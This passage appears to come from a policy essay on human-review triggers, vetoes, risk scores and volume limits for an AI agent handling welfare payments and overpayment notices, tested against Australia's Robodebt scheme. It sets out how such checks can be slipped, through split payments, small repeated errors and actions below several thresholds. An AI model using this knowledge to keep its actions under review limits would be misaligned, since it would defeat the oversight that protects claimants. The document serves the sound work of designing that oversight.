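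| Make actions reversible | If the irreversibility trigger never fires, 1,507 reviews remain | Not enough alone |
| Slow the agent | It can take about 5,690 actions a day | Claimants wait longer |
| Hire staff | The office needs 36 reviewers | 16 more salaries |
| Withdraw a task | If people issue the overpayment notices, 1,646 reviews remain | Staff have to prepare the notices |

The office can't raise the threshold for the legal trigger to save time, so all the savings must come from the other four triggers. Taking the notices away from the agent saves less work than it appears to, because employees would then have to prepare them. If each notice takes 30 minutes, the 200 daily notices would take 100 hours, which would require more than 14 employees. The office might still withdraw the task if the agent's notices were often wrong.

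Making actions reversible helps more if claimants also recover their losses quickly. If the office could correct every mistake within a week, the consequence trigger would stop firing too. That would leave 1,153 reviews, which 22 reviewers could handle, so the office would need only two more people. It won't manage this for every mistake, but it should try before hiring 16 people or making everyone wait. It should slow the agent during a temporary surge.

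### Ways to combine the triggers

The capacity sum assumes that any one trigger is enough to stop an action. This rule is easy to explain, and a low reading on one criterion can't cancel a high reading on another. But it misses actions that fall just below several limits. If a claim is slightly unusual, a $480 payment that could leave someone $95 short might pass every test even though its combined risk is considerable.

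A weighted score can catch such actions by adding up partial risks:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x measures how strongly the action meets one criterion, each w is the weight the office gives that criterion, and the agent stops if S reaches a cut-off. In the simplest version, each trigger that fires counts as one point and the agent stops at two points. Only about 148 actions a day would then need review, well within capacity. But on about 340 of the 400 actions with adverse legal effects, no other trigger would fire, so the agent could demand $80 from someone without human review. Canada's questionnaire has the same weakness, because low scores in other areas can offset an irreversible effect.

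The third option is to let some criteria stop the agent on their own and to score the rest. Legal significance and value conflict suit the first group because they concern who has the authority to decide. The other three criteria change the chance or size of a loss, so they fit the first section's rule. If a review costs $8 and catches 60% of errors, the agent should ask for one when the chance of an error times the unrecoverable loss it would cause exceeds $13.33.

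For example, the office might expect to recover half of a mistaken $400 payment if it went to a known bank account and nothing if it went to a new one. It might estimate the chance of an error at 1% for an ordinary claim and 5% for an unusual one.

| | Known account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | $2 | $4 |
| Unusual claim | $10 | $20 |

Only the payment with both features needs review. If any one trigger were enough, three of the four payments would need it. The score still misses cases where the office has underestimated the chance of an error, and it can undervalue a small loss to someone who has no savings.

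Vetoes plus a score are the best of the three options for this office, but the vetoes stop 784 actions a day, which leaves only 266 reviews for the other 9,216. If more than 266 of those score above $13.33, the office has to hire reviewers or knowingly skip reviews that are worth more than they cost. It could also ask the minister to rank more of its aims. If that halved the number of value conflicts, the vetoes would stop 592 actions and leave 458 reviews for the score.

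### Limits on cumulative effect

An error can be too small to trigger a review and still cost a lot when the agent repeats it. Suppose the agent makes 1,800 payments a day, averaging $150, then misreads a rule and adds $20 to each one. The office loses $36,000 a day, or $180,000 in a working week, without any payment looking unusual.

A daily limit of $350,000 would miss this error, because the new total is $306,000. The office should also hold payments when the daily average payment differs from last month's by more than 10%. An increase from $150 to $170 is 13%, so the payment system would hold the payments on the first day if it checked each batch before releasing it.

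The $500 limit needs to cover everything the agent pays one person in a month. Otherwise two payments of $300 would avoid it.

Overpayment notices also need a volume limit. If the agent normally drafts 200 a day and one day drafts 400, the system should hold the extra notices and alert a senior official outside the debt unit. Reviewers who each see a few dozen cases might not notice the increase. The World Economic Forum also suggests spending caps and rate limits, mainly to control the cost of running an agent, but a benefits office should use them to limit harm to claimants as well.

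### Revising the thresholds

The office needs to find out what its triggers miss. Reviewers can check 100 randomly chosen actions a day that no trigger caught, though this uses some of the reviews left for the score. If they found four errors in 2,000 checks over 20 working days, the error rate would be 0.2%. With about 9,000 unreviewed actions a day, that suggests 18 misses a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 46.

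The office can use the same sample to test whether a trigger is useful. If reviewers find errors in 0.2% of randomly selected actions and 2% of those flagged by the novelty trigger, the trigger is finding errors at ten times the random rate. If they find errors in only 0.2% of flagged actions, the trigger does no better than chance and the office should replace it. These figures depend on reviewers recognising errors, so a second person should check some of their approvals.

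| When | What the office checks | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Backlog, total payments, unanswered cases | A duty manager can slow or stop the agent |
| Monthly | Random checks, corrections, successful appeals | The data team can adjust the novelty trigger and the score |
| Every six months | Planted errors, misses among different groups | The agency head renews the authorisation and publishes the thresholds |
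| Immediately | A serious miss, a new law, a new model or a new tool | Every affected action needs approval until staff have checked 450 without an error |

One serious miss is enough for the office to tighten a threshold, but it needs a record of good results before loosening one. Appeals can take months, so a month with few reported mistakes doesn't prove that the agent made few.

Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorted incoming documents and emailed them to the relevant department. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers stopped requiring approval for every email and required it only when the system's confidence was low. A misdirected email still reached an employee who could spot the mistake, but an overpayment notice goes to a claimant who may assume the office is right. The same accuracy would therefore not justify relaxing the approval requirement for overpayment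 notices.

### Testing the design on Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to claim back supposed overpayments of benefits on a huge scale. Robodebt was much simpler than an AI agent, but it carried out one of this agent's tasks. Unless another source is named, the details below come from the official inquiry's overview of the scheme, as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

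Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight. Robodebt took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period of employment, often a whole financial year. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared, and they didn't explain the difference, the system could raise a debt.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income for the other half. She has earned $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150, the system concludes that she was overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. It demands $5,525 plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. (The benefit rule is invented, but the penalty was part of the scheme.)

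Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if a discrepancy remained, asked employers for more specific pay records. Robodebt shifted this work to recipients, who had to find evidence going back up to five years. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact.

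Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the Royal Commission's report found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating or notifying debts during Robodebt's online phase, which began in 2016 (quoted in AIhub, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023).

The government originally planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had handled. Totals for the whole scheme differ because they measure different things. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* says 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) says the government wrongly recovered more than A$750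 million from 381,000 people.

| Trigger | Would it have fired? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | No | The office could cancel a notice in its own records |
| Consequence transfer | Yes | Debts often ran to thousands of dollars |
| Novelty, distance from past claims | Mostly no | Irregular earnings were normal |
| Novelty, new method | Yes | The department had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances |
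| Value conflict | No | The law already required actual fortnightly income |
| Legal significance | Yes | Every notice reclaimed a benefit |
| Limit on the number of notices | Yes | Volume rose from about 20,000 files a year to 20,000 notifications a week |

According to Information Age, people borrowed money or spent retirement savings to pay debts they didn't owe. Cancelling a notice does not undo that, so the irreversibility trigger's failure to catch these cases shows a weakness in the design. The consequence trigger would have caught them, but a better irreversibility test would also consider what the recipient might do after reading the notice.

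The distance measure would have failed for a different reason. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings, so a measure designed to flag unusual claimants would have missed most of these people. The trigger for new methods would have been more useful, because the averaging method was new. If staff had compared the first averaged debts with payslips, they would probably have found errors almost immediately.

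The capacity calculation would also have exposed a staffing problem. The scheme sent 20,000 notifications a week, or 4,000 every working day. If each review under the old process took two hours, a figure invented for illustration, the department would have needed more than 1,100 officers. The Royal Commission found that removing staff from the process was critical to the predicted savings, so the scheme depended on omitting the human review that this design requires.

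### Why triggers would not have stopped the policy

Senior officials could have kept human review and told reviewers to approve debts calculated from averaged income. A reviewer would have seen the employer's total, the averaged income and no reply from the recipient. If the department's rules counted this as proof of a debt, she would have had little reason to refuse.

Sending in evidence did not always stop a debt. barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces parliamentary evidence from a worker whose pay varied with each shift. When the worker told the benefits agency about this, it said to guess. The worker later supplied some payslips, but they made no difference to the debt.

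In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the Commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time, although Social Services raised the need for legislation early in 2015. Ministers learned from a February 2015 briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary.

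More warnings followed once people received the notices. By January 2017 the media were reporting wrong debts and a young man's suicide, and the main welfare council had written to the minister about the errors. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. In 2020 it reached a class action settlement worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. It also reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

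The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and public servants' efforts to please ministers who wanted savings. It adds that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs did not effectively hinder the scheme. Another warning from inside the department would probably have been as ineffective as the earlier ones.

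The design therefore needs a control that the department can't change alone. For example, the records system could refuse to issue a new kind of debt until a government lawyer outside the department had confirmed its legal basis in writing. An outside body would also have to approve any increase in the number of notices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made related recommendations, including that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include the relevant legal advice. It also recommended that staff not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. The Commission suggested considering a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but auditing is weaker than the power to stop a system, and Robodebt continued after the Ombudsman investigated it.

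Even with an outside lock, a determined government could have asked parliament to make averaging lawful. That would have meant retrospectively changing the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission was certain the change would have met opposition in parliament and from the public. The lock would have forced ministers to make their case in public before the first notice went out.

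iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and said it would consider a legal framework and an audit body for automated decisions. By April 2026 it had created neither, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026). The piece describes newer assessment programmes in which a reviewer, even at a tribunal, can only order another assessment and have the system decide again. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.
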